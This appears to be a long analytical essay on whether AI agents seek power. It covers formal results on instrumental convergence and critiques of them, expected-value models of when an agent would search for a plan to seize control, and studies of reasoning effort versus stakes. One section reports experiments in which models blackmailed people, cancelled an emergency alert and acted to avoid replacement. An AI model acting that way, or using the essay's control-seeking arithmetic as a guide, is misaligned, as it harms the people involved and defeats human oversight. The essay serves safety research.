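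The theorem covers any set of scores. Shuffling which states get which scores, in every possible way, produces many versions of an objective. If the permanent outcomes one choice can lead to include a copy of those the other can lead to, then at least as many versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Being switched off usually leads to a single outcome and staying on leads to many, so most versions favour staying on.

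The best choice can still be the one that gives the agent less power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one road leads to two final places, and another leads to those two and a third. The second road gives the agent more power, but the first is more direct. If the scores are random, one of the first two places is the best in two cases out of three, and the agent should then take the direct road. Turner and colleagues also show that the tendency to prefer more options depends on looking ahead, since an agent that counts only the next moment has no general reason for it.

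*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from agents that choose perfectly to any agent whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. If the agent with the three rooms accepts any state that scores at least 3 and picks at random between the two that qualify, it ends up off a quarter of the time across the 24 orders, as often as the perfect agent. So does an agent that picks one state at random. Being easily satisfied therefore doesn't make shutdown more likely here.

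The example makes every outcome equally easy to find, so it is weaker evidence against the bounded-search objection than it looks. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a case where some outcomes are much harder to find. An agent goes left or right and then chooses from an astronomically large number of actions. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one outcome, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. A perfect agent has more power on the right, where it can reach three outcomes. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones, so for practical purposes it can reach only one outcome on the right and has more power on the left, where it can reach two.

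If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach the three easy outcomes gets 3/4 on average, and one that can reach all five gets 5/6. The rare actions add only 1/12 to the average, and finding them would take longer than any agent has.

### Thorstad's critique

Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents which look far ahead will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the gap between their theorems and this conjecture is very wide.

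Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power. Arguments about catastrophe depend on a still stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nations, which want power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

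Thorstad then objects that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. An agent that has already decided to take over would need to avoid shutdown, but this doesn't show that agents will want to take over. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also compatible with any goal, including benefiting humanity or saving the whales.

His most inventive objection changes the example instead of the interpretation. It replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. With 97 dream states and three rooms, there are 100 final states, and a room has the top score in only 3% of the shuffled objectives. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose Dreamland. If they really would, the danger is easy to remove. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent sees little difference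 between one sheep and another, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

Thorstad also doubts that the shuffled objectives are much evidence about a real agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two scores would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles in which he is a villain, without making him any more likely to be one.

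These objections work well against arguments that count objectives, but they are much weaker against Omohundro's robot, which values only winning games and so does badly if it is switched off or spends its time on something else. When an agent's objective is known, there is no need to ask what most objectives would favour. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their desires, though Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that a problematic kind of power-seeking needs more assumptions about the agent. Disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

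The assumptions that matter are therefore about what training produces, and Thorstad expects language models to do fairly well in this respect. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what an agent will do in the middle of a long task, since the agents at Hugging Face could often state the rules they were breaking.

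### Short tasks

Step 1 of the argument requires a goal that extends into the future, and many tasks end too soon for power to be useful. Suppose an agent produces 1 unit an hour and could double its rate by spending 10 hours getting control of a second machine. Over a task of T hours, it would produce T units without the machine and 2 × (T − 10) with it. The second machine increases output only if the task lasts more than 20 hours.

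Greater power doesn't remove this limit. If an agent could multiply its output by a thousand but needed 10,000 hours to get into that position, the task would have to last at least 10,010 hours, or about 14 months. An agent that had to finish within a year would have no reason to try.

Gradual discounting has a similar effect. An agent that works forever but values each hour's output 1% less than the previous hour's would spend at most 68 hours to double its rate of output. If it discounted by 0.1% an hour, it would spend up to 692 hours. As developers give agents longer tasks, they also make it worthwhile for the agents to put more effort into gaining power.

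A short task offers less protection if the agent has learned to value the means for their own sake. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks a language model trained on a lot of text is much less likely to make this mistake. But an agent that has found access and credentials useful in many long tasks might also collect them in a short one, even when it gains nothing by doing so.

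### When looking for power pays

Even an agent with a long horizon must find a plan for gaining control, and the plan must work. Suppose an agent's ordinary plan is worth 100 by its own objective, and control of far greater resources would be worth W. Only one plan in a million would give it a realistic chance of control. It examines plans at random and loses 0.001 for each one, so it loses 1,000 on average by the time it finds a workable plan. A workable plan succeeds only 10% of the time. If it fails, people shut the agent down and it gets nothing.

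Trying the plan is worth 0.1 × W on average, but the agent has to give up the 100 it would have earned. Looking therefore pays only if

0.1W − 100 > 1,000,

which means that W must be above 11,000, or 110 times the value of the ordinary plan. If a is the value of the ordinary plan, C is the average cost of finding a workable plan and p is its chance of success, the condition is

W > (a + C) ÷ p.

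| Average cost of finding a plan | Chance that the plan succeeds | Prize needed before looking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 11,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 1,100 |
| 0 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 1,222 |
| 10 | 90% | 122 |

A bounded agent may therefore be right never to look for a way to seize control. When search takes a lot of effort, that effort is the main deterrent. When search takes little effort, the risk of failure deters the agent more, and removing the remaining effort lowers the required prize only from 1,100 to 1,000. A more capable agent is likely to search with less effort and succeed more often. With both changes, control needs to be worth only 22% more than the ordinary plan.

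Every plan the agent in this calculation examines has the same chance of being workable, so its reason to examine the next one never changes. It doesn't search at all for a prize of 10,000, but for a prize of 12,000 it searches until it finds a workable plan. The ticket player, by contrast, increases effort gradually. Testers who had only seen the agent handle prizes of up to 10,000 would have no warning that it would search this far at 12,000.

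Real agents wouldn't know how common workable plans are. If an agent thinks there is only a one in ten chance that any exist, the prize has to exceed 101,000 before it starts, and each failure gives it more reason to stop. But an agent might avoid most of the searching, for example if it already knows a plan from its training. Agents with a shared goal could also divide the search, as the agents at Hugging Face divided their work. With 700 agents, each one's share of the 1,000 would be about 1.43, and the required prize would fall to about 1,014.

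As with the cauldron, a limited objective protects people only while the ordinary plan works well. If an agent can score at most 100 and its ordinary plan is worth only 1, the prize needed with the figures in the last row is only about 12, well within the agent's limit.

Seizing control of everything also takes more effort than gaining any other kind of power. Suppose an agent with a score of 100 can find an unguarded spare machine that would raise its score to 105. The attempt takes effort worth 1 point, has a 99% chance of success, and leaves the agent with a score of 0 if it fails. It is worth 0.99 × 105 − 1 = 102.95, which is more than 100, so the agent takes the machine. The calculation supports Thorstad's distinction. Limited agents may often have reason to pursue some power but seldom the catastrophic kind, although people might not notice how much the small gains add up to.

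If the agent gives any weight to harm, the prize must be larger still. Suppose success would cause people a loss of L, and the agent counts that loss at a fraction w of its real size. The condition then becomes W > wL + (a + C) ÷ p. With a loss of 1,000,000 and a weight of 1%, the minimum prize in the first row rises from 11,000 to 21,000. Thorstad describes two ways this protection could fail. In "catastrophic underweighting", w is far too small. In "rapid swamping", the agent can reach a W so large that it outweighs even a reasonable concern for people.

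### The same size, different directions

None of this settles whether people should want the agent to search. Suppose an agent that runs a region's flood defences scores 1 for each home it saves. Its ordinary plan saves 100 homes. A rare plan that coordinates every reservoir and pump has a 10% chance of saving 12,000 homes and otherwise saves none. With the costs in the first row of the table, the agent searches for the rare plan. That plan saves 0.1 × 12,000 − 100 = 1,100 more homes on average than the ordinary one, so the search benefits both people and the agent.

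Suppose an agent that runs a computing centre could raise its score to 12,000 by taking the region's water for cooling, which would leave residents 12,000 worse off. The agent has the same reason to search as the flood agent, but its search leaves residents 1,200 worse off on average. As in the chess final, you can't tell from the size of the stakes whether the two sides want the same outcome.

When the agent's gain is the residents' loss, the threshold makes matters worse. The agent ignores every prize below 11,000 and pursues those above it, so it acts against the residents only when they have a lot to lose.

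The same agent can also change from one case to the other. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. If people arranged things so that it got the most decimals by cooperating with them, it would behave well. If it later expected to get more decimals by destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once. Years of cooperation would not have shown that it wanted what people want.

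An agent's tendency to avoid irreversible changes can likewise serve people's interests or conflict with them. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent moving through a room will tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, since breaking it removes options, and this suits people who like the vase. But deleting the agent removes almost all of its options, so a preference for keeping options also gives it a reason to resist deletion, unless it is unsure of its own objective and takes a person's wish to stop it as evidence about what it should do.

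### The "Agentic Misalignment" experiments

In June 2025, Anthropic published simulated experiments in which language models faced some of these conflicts. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*, the models had harmless business objectives, and then faced either a threat to their existence or a change of company direction that conflicted with their objective. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later paper on agents that conceal crimes, describes the set-up as a fictional corporation whose emails the model could read. In many cases, the model acted against the company to defend its original goal or avoid replacement, sometimes through blackmail. The 96% blackmail rate reported in Nolan (2025), *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, is the highest for any model, not a typical rate.

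The two kinds of pressure correspond to two of Bostrom's instrumental goals. Replacement threatens the agent's continued existence, and a new company direction threatens the goal it was working towards. For software, Bostrom thinks protecting the goal is more basic, because a copy or a successor with the same goal would do just as well. His argument doesn't explain why a model would blackmail someone to avoid replacement by a successor that would pursue the same objective. A fear of death learned from human writing might explain it, or the model might be continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine.

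The experiments also reveal little about how far a model would search for power. The model already had the emails, so finding a plan took almost no effort, and its ordinary plan was about to become worthless. In the formula, a and C are both close to zero, so the choice depends mainly on whether the model gives the prize more weight than the harm. The experiments are therefore a useful test of Thorstad's optimism. A model that can explain why blackmail is wrong may still choose it when its objective is under threat.

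In the most extreme version, a company executive was trapped in a room while the oxygen and temperature fell. This set off an automatic alert to the emergency services, and the models often cancelled it and left him to die. Anthropic itself called this scenario "highly improbable". It also required almost no search, because the model could stop the rescue in a single step. Anthropic advised companies to be cautious about giving such models access to sensitive information with little human oversight. This advice concerns the terms in the formula that a company can control, since a model without the emails has to search much harder for something to use.

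The experiments tested the leading models of mid-2025, and their rates can't be applied to the models of 2026. If a newer model refuses to blackmail anyone in a fictional company, that doesn't show that it would refuse in a real one, because it may have learned to recognise this kind of scenario. The agents at Hugging Face are a better guide to how far a model will search, because they had to find a plan for themselves.

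## Whether current models think harder when consequences are larger

The most direct way to test whether an agent's stakes match people's is to measure its effort. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can often count the tokens in those steps. If researchers also know how much a mistake on each task would harm people, they can check whether the reasoning gets longer as the harm increases.

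### Reasoning length on coding tasks

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems from open-source software projects. The benchmark counts every failure equally, whether the result is a badly worded help page or a corrupted customer database. The study therefore used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to read each problem with its correct fix and grade the consequences of deploying a wrong one.

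| Grade | What a wrong fix would cause | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosmetic faults, such as errors in formatting, documentation or log messages | 60 |
| 1 | A contained fault, such as a wrong result or a crash in an unusual case | 196 |
| 2 | Silent data corruption, a security hole, irreversible deletion, or wrong results that other systems use before anyone notices | 44 |

They then measured the rank correlation between the grades and the length of five models' reasoning. This correlation is near +1 if a model nearly always reasons longer about more serious tasks and near 0 if there is no tendency either way.

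| Model | Tasks | Token limit | Rank correlation | Extra reasoning, grade 2 over grade 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 300 | 4,096 | +0.002 | none reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 16,000 | +0.203 | 20.5% |
| o4-mini | 171 | 12,000 | +0.239 | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 300 | 8,192 | hit the limit on 99.3% of tasks | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 171 | 24,000 | hit the limit on 54% of tasks | |

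We can learn little from the last two models, because a model that uses its whole allowance on almost every task would do so whether or not it was sensitive to consequences. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini, the link is probably real, since chance alone would produce correlations this large less than 1% of the time. But it is weak, and Qwen3-8B shows no link.

The true link could be somewhat stronger, because errors in the grades would hide part of it. When a DeepSeek model graded the same 300 tasks, it agreed with the first model on only 48% of them, and it gave the top grade to 54.7%, compared with the first model's 14.7%. Three people also graded 75 of the tasks, and their majority grades agreed only moderately with the first model's.

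The grades do capture something that matters to the software's maintainers. Maintainers sometimes copy an important fix into older versions still in use. They had done this for 8.3% of grade 0 fixes, 20.6% of grade 1 and 41.9% of grade 2. Some of this pattern comes from differences between projects. Within single projects, the link was weaker and could have been chance.

### Serious tasks are not harder tasks

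A model might think longer about serious tasks only because they are harder. To test this, He and colleagues measured each task's difficulty by the share of 16 public coding systems that had failed it. The rank correlation between difficulty and consequence was −0.096, and it stayed between −0.109 and +0.047 with other automatic grading methods. With the human grades it was −0.066, although a sample of 75 tasks would probably miss any correlation smaller than about 0.23.

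Greater difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the extra reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini, but other features of the text might. For example, a report of corrupted data may describe more steps to work through than a report of a spelling mistake.

The result also matters for a model that reasons only to pass its tasks. It would reason longer when it is unsure of its answer, as an agent does when every task carries the same reward. If serious tasks are no harder than trivial ones, this gives people no extra protection where mistakes would hurt them most.

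But even a model that cared about the consequences would have little reason to think longer if thinking didn't help. He and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 80 tasks at five reasoning budgets, with the following pass rates.

| Budget in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 10.0% | 6.4% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

Increasing the budget sixteenfold made no consistent difference. DeepSeek-R1 solved 1 of 80 tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 7 with a limit of 24,000, but it solved none of the most serious tasks at any limit. If longer reasoning barely improves the result, its expected benefit is still close to zero even when a customer database is at stake.

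He and colleagues express this as a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing among tasks. Each task's priority is w × Δ, where w is how bad a failure would be and Δ is how much the extra computing raises the chance of success. A task with a w of 2 and a Δ of 0.05 has a priority of 0.1, while a task with a w of 1 and a Δ of 0.4 has a priority of 0.4, so the less serious task should get the computing. In their data, Δ had almost no correlation with consequence (+0.09). Even an ideal allocation would therefore match the consequence grades only loosely, so a low correlation between grade and reasoning length does not prove that a model is ignoring the consequences.

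### Giving serious tasks more computing

He and colleagues also tested letting something outside the model decide where the effort goes. They treated the four weakest of the 16 public systems as a cheap tier and the four strongest as a premium tier. On average, the cheap tier solved 7% of the grade 2 tasks and the premium tier 59%. They then compared ways of choosing which tasks to send to the premium tier, with a limit of a quarter of the 300 tasks.

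| How they chose the premium quarter | Success on grade 2 tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks that most systems had failed | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| At random | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| The tasks a model predicted to be hardest | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| The tasks a model predicted to be most serious | 51.1% | 18.4% |
| The most serious tasks by the reference grades | 58.5% | 18.7% |

The random figure is about what one would expect, since a 59% success rate on a quarter of the tasks and 7% on the rest averages to 20%. Choosing the hardest tasks did worse than choosing at random because no system could solve 76 of the 300 tasks, so using premium computing on those 76 wasted it.

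Giving serious tasks priority raised success on them but lowered it on the others, so overall success barely changed. The totals imply that success on the 256 less serious tasks fell from about 18% under random choice to about 13%. Prioritizing serious tasks helps a good deal if someone would rather have a crash than corrupted data, but not if they value all tasks equally.

The predictions behind the 51.1% result came from Qwen2.5-7B, which read only the problem report and not the correct fix. It identified 39 of the 44 grade 2 tasks and never put one in grade 0, but 45 of the 84 tasks it put in grade 2 belonged in grade 1. Still, the report usually contained enough information for a small model to recognize that a mistake would be serious, at least when asked. The reasoning models had the same kind of information but mostly did not reason much longer because of it.

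Sending a task to the premium tier gives it to a better system rather than making one model try harder, so He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 127 tasks using only Claude Sonnet 4.5, with eight separate attempts at each chosen task and one at each of the rest. Unlike longer reasoning, more attempts did help, raising the pass rate from 14.2% to 37.0%. Giving the extra attempts to the tasks predicted to be serious led to 18.6% fewer failures, weighted by grade, than giving them to the hardest tasks, and about 10% fewer than choosing tasks at random. They counted a task as solved if any of the eight attempts worked, so the gain assumes that someone can recognise the working attempt.

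Outside coding, choosing which questions to send to the premium models by consequence did not always work best. On 150 mathematics problems, the premium models helped most with the hardest problems, and choosing by difficulty worked best. When He and colleagues assigned artificial severities to the errors, choosing by consequence did worse than choosing by difficulty if the worst errors were 10 times as bad as the mildest, and slightly better at 30 times. On a set of finance questions, the premium models were hardly better than the cheap one, so it made little difference which questions they received.

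### Less reasoning at high stakes

Models may even think less when told that more is at stake. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to play a manager who assigns projects to either a human worker or an AI system. For each project, the model learned how much more accurate one worker would be than the other, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work. Each project was also labelled low, medium or high stakes, which the instructions defined as importance to the organisation. Six hundred people made the same kind of decision.

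Researchers could count reasoning tokens for ten of the models. All ten used more when the two considerations conflicted, for instance when the human would enjoy the project but do it worse. All except Gemini 4 used fewer at high stakes than at low stakes.

This may be good metareasoning, though it seems to contradict the reply from stakes. Collins and colleagues estimated how many points of enjoyment make up for one point of accuracy. For people, the figure rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 6.11 at high stakes. Suppose the human worker would be 10 points less accurate than the AI system but would enjoy the project 40 points more. At low stakes, 10 points of accuracy are worth about 30 points of enjoyment, so the human narrowly gets the project. At high stakes, they are worth about 61, so the AI system gets it.

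The models reacted much more strongly. At high stakes, 11 of the 21 had a figure above 20, which means that 10 points of accuracy would outweigh 200 points of enjoyment, on a scale that stops at 100. Five always chose the more accurate worker when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. When a model weighs accuracy this heavily, accuracy alone settles the choice, so the range is large but the gain from thinking is almost zero, as with the driver on the cliff road.

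If any of the reasoning was wasteful, it was probably the extra tokens the models spent on close decisions about low-stakes projects. The instructions called these projects "not very important", and the better choice could improve things only slightly.

The reasoning may also be shorter because the words "high stakes" trigger a stock rule, such as always picking the more accurate worker, which takes few words to apply. In this experiment, the rule and careful weighing lead to the same choice. They would lead to different choices if the accuracy figures were unreliable, because a careful manager would check the figures before an important decision. The models couldn't check them, because the prompt contained everything they could learn. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show how hard an agent will search when it can look for more information or new plans.

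Collins and colleagues' analysis of token use was exploratory, and the stakes in their study were a company's priorities, not anyone's safety. But they included recent models, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which both decide whether to reason on a given project. The only clear links in the coding study came from two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini. Those links were weak and may not hold for the models' successors.

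### Stakes in a model's internal activity

A model that doesn't reason longer about serious tasks might be failing to detect that they are serious. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for signs of such detection inside Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They trained the probes to separate conversations in which the model's output could do substantial harm from those in which it could not. Another model, GPT-4o, generated and labeled all the training examples.

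They then tested the probes on six different sets of text, including medical notes and real conversations with chatbots. On average, the probes ranked a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read and judged the text, while using roughly a millionth of the computing.

A probe would be less useful as an alarm than that score implies. When McKenzie and colleagues set the best one to wrongly flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. If 1 conversation in 100 is high-stakes, then out of 10,000 conversations it would correctly flag 43 and wrongly flag 99. McKenzie and colleagues propose using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a model that takes more compute to run.

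The probes also responded to words that sound serious. One classified a question about picking up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes and ethical-sounding phrases such as "responsible money laundering" lowered the scores of some dangerous requests. The probes may therefore partly measure the tone or topic of a conversation as well as what could go wrong.

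Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about stakes, not that the model uses it to decide how to respond. One way to test whether the model uses it is to change the activations and observe the effect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found the change in activations that separates high-stakes text from low-stakes text, then added it while the model processed low-stakes conversations. At a strength of 1, this moved the average low-stakes activation to the average high-stakes one.

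In one test of the effect, the model answered a yes-or-no question about whether the conversation was high-stakes. In the other, it wrote the next reply, and a second language model scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the reply showed awareness of high stakes. On text like the training examples, both measures changed, and the reply score rose from 4.08 to 7.54 at a strength of 2.

On real conversations, only the first measure changed much. At a strength of 1, the model's yes-or-no answers about whether the situation was serious shifted 72% of the way from those it gave for low-stakes conversations to those it gave for high-stakes ones. At a strength of 2, they shifted 134% of the way. But the score for its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38, and the replies became less coherent.

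This is suggestive evidence that a model can detect stakes without acting on them, but it comes from one small model. Each score averages only 24 replies rated by a single judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Bajwa and Poesio did not compare its ratings with people's. On the same real conversations, their best probe ranked a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one 77% of the time, compared with about 96% for McKenzie and colleagues' probe for the 70B model. A larger model with a clearer internal signal might make more use of it.

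An earlier, smaller experiment seems to show the opposite. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (Cahyono and Subramanian, 2025) reports that a similar change to Qwen2.5-7B made its replies more cautious, but the supporting examples are not convincing. When asked whether to take a walk or do some stretching, the altered model gave advice about buying a laptop. The advice was cautious, but it suggests that the change had also damaged the model's ability to understand the question.

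Cahyono and Subramanian have more useful evidence about another form of effort, asking for information. They put 100 questions to five models about decisions such as leaving a partner or investing an inheritance. DeepSeek's chat model asked six or more questions in 61% of its replies, and o4-mini did so in 51%. GPT-4o asked none in 42% of its replies. The scenarios ranged from clear-cut to ambiguous, and on average the models asked more questions as ambiguity increased. The value of computation predicts this, since an answer is more likely to change the advice when the right choice is unclear. The results don't show a response to stakes, because every scenario involved a major life decision.

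### Penalties that don't change the decision

People can also tell a model directly how large the penalty for a mistake will be. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models test questions that they could answer or decline. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. The prompt stated the penalty, and in some runs the models also reported how confident they were.

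A wrong answer loses λ times what a right one gains, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). The best policy is the same for the customer deciding whether to queue at the bank.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average points for answering when 67% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | +0.64 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.34 |
| 10 | 90.9% | −2.63 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −32.33 |

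GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set of questions. At that confidence, a model should answer at the two lower penalties and decline at the two higher ones. But the models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made very little difference.

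Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' decisions with the formula's, based on the confidence the models had reported. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. The models had therefore answered questions that their own reported doubts should have led them to decline.

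The models must have been overconfident as well as failing to act on their doubts, because all ten average scores were still below zero after the correction, and declining every question would have scored exactly zero. Qwen3-Next-Think reported an average confidence of 93.5% on these questions, which is above the threshold for answering at a penalty of 10. For many questions at that penalty, answering was the right choice given its reported confidence. A wrongly confident model won't become more careful when the penalty rises slightly, because it estimates that it has little chance of being penalized.

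In Collins and colleagues' study, by contrast, one word changed the models' choices a great deal. The difference may be due to the available actions. A manager who responds to high stakes only has to pick the other worker, whereas a model that responds to a heavy penalty has to decline to answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that current training and leaderboards do not produce models that adjust to risk. If declining to answer earns the same score as a wrong answer, a model learns to answer every time, and a sentence in the prompt may not be enough to change that.

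These penalties are only points in a test, and a model that ignores them might still take harm to a person seriously. Still, the experiment shows that stating the stakes is not enough to make an agent adopt them. The test's designers set the penalty for a wrong answer, and the models behaved as if it were much smaller.

### Whose stakes the reasoning follows

If the length of a model's reasoning reflects how much is at stake for it, Kinniment's ticket game gives a rough way to estimate those stakes. In that game, the length of the search grows with the square root of the stakes, so the stakes grow with the square of the length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned 20.5% longer about the most serious coding tasks than about the least serious. Since 1.205² is about 1.45, it behaved by this measure as though about 45% more depended on the most serious tasks. For o4-mini, the figure is 73%. People would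 presumably consider a corrupted database far more than 73% worse than a formatting error.

These figures don't reliably show what the models care about. The ticket player always gains something by searching longer, but longer reasoning hardly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 fix bugs. If it had correctly expected this, it could have cared a great deal about the database and still stopped early. Conversely, a model may write more about a serious-sounding bug out of habit, while giving the outcome no weight.

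A cleaner test would hold the task constant and vary only the consequences of getting it wrong. He and colleagues came close to this with 100 of their coding tasks. They asked two models to rate from 0 to 100 how bad a wrong fix would be if the software belonged to a hobby project, an internal business tool, a payment service or an industrial control system. DeepSeek's average rating rose from 22.9 for the hobby project to 64.7 for the control system, and GPT-4o's rose from 27.4 to 42.5. The bugs were identical, so the models evidently responded to the context.

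But a model that rates a mistake as serious may not work harder to avoid it. Researchers could give reasoning models the same bugs with the same four descriptions, ask only for a fix, and measure how long the models reason and how many times they test their work. More effort would have to improve the results on these tasks, since otherwise even a model sensitive to the stakes would have no reason to try harder.

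The test would also need a description that sounds serious but doesn't change the consequences, because the probe reacted to emergency exit doors. For example, the bug could be in nuclear plant software that only displays the canteen menu. A model that reasons longer because of what could happen to people should reason about as long on this bug as on one in the hobby project. If it reasons as long as it does on the control system, its effort depends on the wording of the task.

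## Whether tying effort to human consequences would help

If developers trained a model to work harder when a mistake would do people more harm, the effect on safety would depend on how the model used the extra effort. It could search for plans that score better on its own objective, or it could check its existing plan for harm to people. The PocketOS agent needed to check its plan, because checking which environment the volume belonged to might have saved the database. The agents at Hugging Face had been finding new plans for days, and more searching would have given them more ways in.

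### Finding and checking

If harmful plans score highest, as in the ticket game, an agent that searches longer when more is at stake for people will search longest where a harmful plan would do the most damage.

Checking plans reduces the expected harm from searching through more of them. Suppose an agent ends up with a harmful plan one time in 100, the plan would cause people a loss of 1,000,000, and a check catches 90% of harmful plans. The expected loss is 10,000 without a check, 1,000 with one, and 100 with a second, equally effective check whose errors are independent of the first's. If the risk grows in proportion to the number of plans examined, one such check offsets a tenfold increase in search.

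This depends on what the agent does when a plan fails the check. If it goes back to searching until some plan passes, it ends up with either a harmless plan or a harmful one that the check missed. Let h be the share of harmful plans among those the agent would choose on score alone, and d the share of harmful plans that the check catches. The chance that its final plan is harmful is then

h(1 − d) ÷ (1 − hd).

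If the agent instead stops after a failed check and hands the task to a person, the chance is only h(1 − d). The two policies compare as follows when d is 90%.

| Harmful share of the plans it would choose | Searches again after a failed check | Hands over after a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% | 5% |
| 90% | 47% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the agent's standards are so high that only harmful plans meet them, and it keeps submitting these plans until the check wrongly passes one. A check is most reliable for an agent that hasn't searched far, or that has to stop when a plan fails the check.

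Asking the user what they meant is a form of checking, and there is some evidence that today's models don't do more of it when they reason for longer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gave models questions with several possible readings and let them either answer or ask a simulated user for clarification. GPT-5.4-mini, run at five levels of reasoning effort, asked very few questions at every level above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. The researchers infer that the models spend the extra tokens composing a better answer rather than considering whether they need to know more.

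If that holds more widely, turning up a model's reasoning on serious tasks will mostly help it find solutions that score higher. This does no harm when the score captures what people want, as the tests roughly did in He and colleagues' coding experiments. When the score is wrong, more reasoning would help the model get better at something people don't want.

### Capping the search

The opposite rule is to restrict search where people have a lot to lose. Taylor's bound for quantilizers gives a way to work out how much. If a random plan does expected harm E, a plan picked at random from the top share q does expected harm of at most E/q, so designers who will tolerate at most H must set q to at least E/H.

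Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the tolerated harm is 1,000, and scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Loss from a harmful plan | Expected harm of a random plan | Smallest allowed q | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 5,000,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the agent picks a plan at random. The rule makes the agent least competent where people have the most to lose, which is also where they often most need a good decision. Suppose people value the best plan at 20,000. At a loss of 10,000,000, raising q from 0.1 to 1 lowers the average value of the plan from 19,000 to 10,000 and the largest possible expected harm from 10,000 to 1,000. So in the worst case the bound allows, the cap reduces expected harm by 9,000 and the plan's average value by the same amount. In any milder case, people would be better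 off without the cap.

A cap also doesn't prevent careless harm, and if it covers all the agent's computing, it leaves less for checks such as looking inside a folder before deleting it. Designers would want to limit how far the agent searches for ways to do a task without limiting how much it checks. That is hard to arrange for a language model, since reading a file may be part of either. A separate system with its own computing budget could do the checking, so that the agent can't use that budget for something else.

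Someone also has to decide which tasks count as high-stakes. If that decision is based only on the agent's own description of the task, an agent that scores better with a longer search has a reason to make the task sound trivial.

### Giving the agent a reason to ask

Caps and compulsory checks come from outside the agent. Another approach is to include harm to people in the agent's objective, so that it has its own reason to check.

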